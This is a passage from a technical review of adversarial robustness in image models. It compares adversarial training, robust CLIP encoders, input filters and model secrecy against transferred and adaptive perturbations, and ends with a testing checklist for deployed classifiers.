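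Adversarial training looks better against transferred perturbations. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the attack that takes ten small steps succeeded 39.7% of the time against an adversarially trained network, and GRA, a much stronger attack, succeeded 49.7% of the time. Against an ordinary vision transformer, the rates were 7.5% and 46.3%. The success rate counts every wrong label, so most of the 39.7% probably consists of errors that the robust network also makes on unperturbed images. The stronger attack added only 10 points to that rate, compared with about 39 points for the transformer.

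This protection depends on the attacker using ordinary surrogates, since robust ones worked far better than ordinary ones against robust victims in *Defense That Attacks*. It may also depend on the attacker and the victim using the same dataset. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* tested adversarially trained detectors against transferred attacks, and according to *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, the benefit of adversarial training became less reliable when the datasets differed.

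### Robust image-text encoders

Many systems reuse CLIP's image encoder unchanged, so making that one network robust could protect all of them. TeCoA, the first method of this kind, fine-tunes the encoder to match perturbed ImageNet photographs with their class names. This distorts the embeddings of things that are not ImageNet classes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed FARE, which needs no labels:

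minimise over φ the average over x of [ maximum over |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε of |φ(z) − φ₀(x)|² ]

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, φ the new one and z a perturbed version of x. Since z can equal x, a low loss also keeps the embeddings of clean images close to the original ones. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest. The fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet and used about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

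The next table shows average accuracy on 13 image collections that neither method used for fine-tuning. The attacker has the weights.

| Encoder | Training budget | No attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

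FARE lowers clean accuracy by an average of 6 or 12 points, depending on the training budget, but the drop varies widely between datasets. With the training budget of 4, accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. On PCAM, a two-class collection of tissue images, the same encoder scored about 50% with or without an attack, which is no better than guessing. Excluding PCAM, FARE and TeCoA both average about 31% in the bottom right of the table.

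*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested classification, segmentation and visual question answering on images that varied naturally rather than through attacks. Robust versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most cases.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, replaced ImageNet with a million captioned pictures from the web and kept CLIP's own training loss. On 14 unseen collections, accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 1 rose from 0.05% to 37.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 62.0% to 55.8%. At a budget of 4, only 4.0% remained. They also tested variants of ImageNet, using a weaker attack at a budget of 1:

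| Test images | No attack | Under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.4% | 31.2% | 59% |
| Artistic renditions | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70% |
| Sketches | 37.1% | 25.4% | 68% |
| Objects at odd angles and in odd places | 22.4% | 10.7% | 48% |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 13.3% | 4.0% | 30% |

Here robustness carries over to art better than to difficult photographs, unlike in the CIFAR-10 models. This is probably because CLIP had already learned from pictures in many styles, whereas the CIFAR-10 models had seen only small photographs. A robust encoder with broad pretraining therefore looks like a better starting point for classifying paintings than a robust ImageNet classifier, though no one seems to have compared the two directly on this task.

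Robust encoders did very well against transferred perturbations from ordinary models. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed photographs to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions and gave them to LLaVA, which uses the same CLIP encoder with a different language model. The table shows caption scores at a budget of 4, where higher is better:

| LLaVA's encoder | Clean images | Transferred attack | Direct attack |
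|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| FARE, training budget 2 | 109.9 | 115.9 | 31.0 |
| FARE, training budget 4 | 102.4 | 108.8 | 40.9 |

(The scores under attack come from a sample of 500 images, which probably explains why some exceed the clean scores.)

The gap between the last two columns matters because anyone can download the FARE encoders. An attacker who suspects that the victim uses one can fit the perturbation directly on it, and the result may then be closer to the last column.

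Protection also depends on the type of perturbation. Huang and colleagues found that FARE and TeCoA encoders resisted their universal perturbations when the change to each pixel was limited, but remained vulnerable to visible patches and to perturbations with a limit on total length.

An owner fine-tuning a network for a new task can start from a robust or an ordinary one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 pretrained networks on six tasks with little training data, using adversarial training in every case. Robust starting networks did better when fine-tuning was limited to a few passes through the data or to the last layer. When all layers were trained for 50 passes, ordinary convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled collections often did best.

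### Filtering and purification

A filter changes the image before the network processes it, and is meant to remove the perturbation while keeping the content. Blurring or shrinking the image cancels a fine checkerboard pattern but leaves a change that covers a whole patch.

JPEG compression rewrites each block of the image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. If it rounds to the nearest multiple of 20, a strength of 63 becomes 60. A perturbation that raises the strength from 63 to 68 disappears, because 68 also rounds to 60. But a perturbation that raises it to 71 grows from 8 to 20, because 71 rounds to 80.

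Diffusion purification first buries the perturbation in noise:

x_noisy = √a × (x + δ) + √(1 − a) × ξ

Here ξ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, a is a number between 0 and 1, and pixel values run from −1 to 1. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step to produce a clean-looking picture. With a = 0.8, a perturbation of 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 shrinks to about 14, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 57. This noise hides a fine pattern. But if the perturbation shifts a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the same direction, averaging over the patch's 256 pixels reduces the noise's standard deviation to 57/16 ≈ 3.6, so the shift of 14 stands out and the diffusion model may keep it.

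Wang and colleagues tested four such defences against perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 at a budget of 16. HGD and NRP are networks trained to remove perturbations. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common label. The table shows success rates, which include any errors the defended network makes without an attack:

| Attack | VGG-16, no defence | HGD | NRP | Randomised smoothing | Diffusion purification |
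|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small steps | 36.5% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 26.2% | 8.7% |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 47.5% | 61.3% | 30.5% | 22.9% |
| PI-FGSM | 74.9% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 35.0% | 38.3% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 43.1% | 41.3% |

A tester who used only the first attack would think HGD almost solved the problem. PI-FGSM, which spreads its changes over neighbouring pixels, beat VMI-FGSM by 15 points against diffusion purification, although VMI-FGSM transfers much better to ordinary transformers. This fits the argument that coarse perturbations survive the noise that purification adds.

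None of these attackers adapted to the filter. An attacker who expects one can place a similar filter in front of the surrogate and average the gradients over many random draws. Li and colleagues exclude most filters from their benchmark because many resist only attackers who ignore them, and because researchers have not agreed on how to test the rest. The rates in the table therefore make the filters look more effective than they are. Simple filters did defeat the perturbations that artists use to protect their pictures, but in that case the copier applies the filter after the artist has perturbed the picture, and the artist can't respond. The owner of a classifier has to choose the filter before the attack, so the attacker can adapt to it.

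A weak test can also make other defences look strong. Xing and colleagues found that TGA-ZSR, a robust version of CLIP, kept 37.9% accuracy under one standard attack but only 0.07% under AutoAttack at the same budget. To guard against this, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use AutoAttack as the common test in *RobustBench*, and ask for attacks tailored to the defence when AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness.

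### What secrecy buys

Keeping a model's weights secret reduces the risk if they differ from public ones. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, a study of 60 detectors, attackers who had the weights succeeded on more than 99% of images, compared with an average of 7% or 20% for attackers using a single surrogate.

Hiding the backbone and training data helps less against an attacker who has many surrogates. The pool's combined success rate was 64.5% without surrogates that had the victim's exact backbone or complete training set, and 96.4% when those were added. Some of that increase comes from having more tries per image.

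How much each secret protects a model depends on what the attacker already has. The table combines these results with those on paintings, proxy photographs and class names. The ranges for similar images and for backbones come only from the results on deepfake detectors and apply to an attacker with one surrogate.

| What the attacker has | Hiding the training images | Hiding the backbone | Hiding the labels |
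|---|---|---|---|
| The full training set | No longer possible | 13 to 22 points | No value, since the data include them |
| Similar images | 3 to 19 points | 13 to 22 points | Little, since the attacker can guess them |
| Unrelated images and a public network | Little: up to 12 points with paintings | Much against a single surrogate, less against a pool | None against untargeted attacks |
| Class names and CLIP | Little for everyday objects, more for specialised classes | Little, since CLIP need not match it | Much, if the attacker can't guess them |
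| Nothing | Little, since the attack uses no images | Little, since the attack uses no surrogate | Little, since the attack uses no labels |

Keeping a model's pretraining secret helps in principle. The stronger of the two attacks on the detectors transferred on 27% to 33% of images when the surrogate and victim had the same kind of pretraining, and on 6% to 12% when they didn't. But an attacker can cover the popular kinds of pretraining by downloading a few models.

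Labels are hard to hide because most services return them, and approximate label names work nearly as well for an attacker as exact ones. Services may gain more by limiting repeated submissions, which weakens attackers who try many versions of an image, and by returning only labels, which slows attackers who rely on queries.

### An order of checks

A team that deploys a model fine-tuned from a public network can test it in this order:

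1. Record the public checkpoint, the layers the team retrained and the way the software prepares images. If only the last layer is new, treat the weights as public.
2. Measure accuracy on clean images and with random noise of the same size as the planned attack, separately for each kind of image the model will receive.
3. Fit universal perturbations on the public checkpoint, using a varied public photograph collection. Attack an early layer and a late one, because the better choice depends on the fine-tuning.
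4. Run a strong per-image attack from several other surrogates, including a transformer, networks with the same pretraining and, if the model is robust, a robust network. Report the average for one try and the result for the whole pool.
5. Attack the model directly with AutoAttack. The difference from the previous two steps shows how much of its safety depends on secrecy.
6. If the risk is too high, try a robust starting network first, and check what it costs in clean accuracy on the team's own classes. Add a filter only as an extra layer.
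7. Repeat the attacks on the defended model, with the filter included in the attacker's optimisation, and again whenever the team changes the checkpoint.
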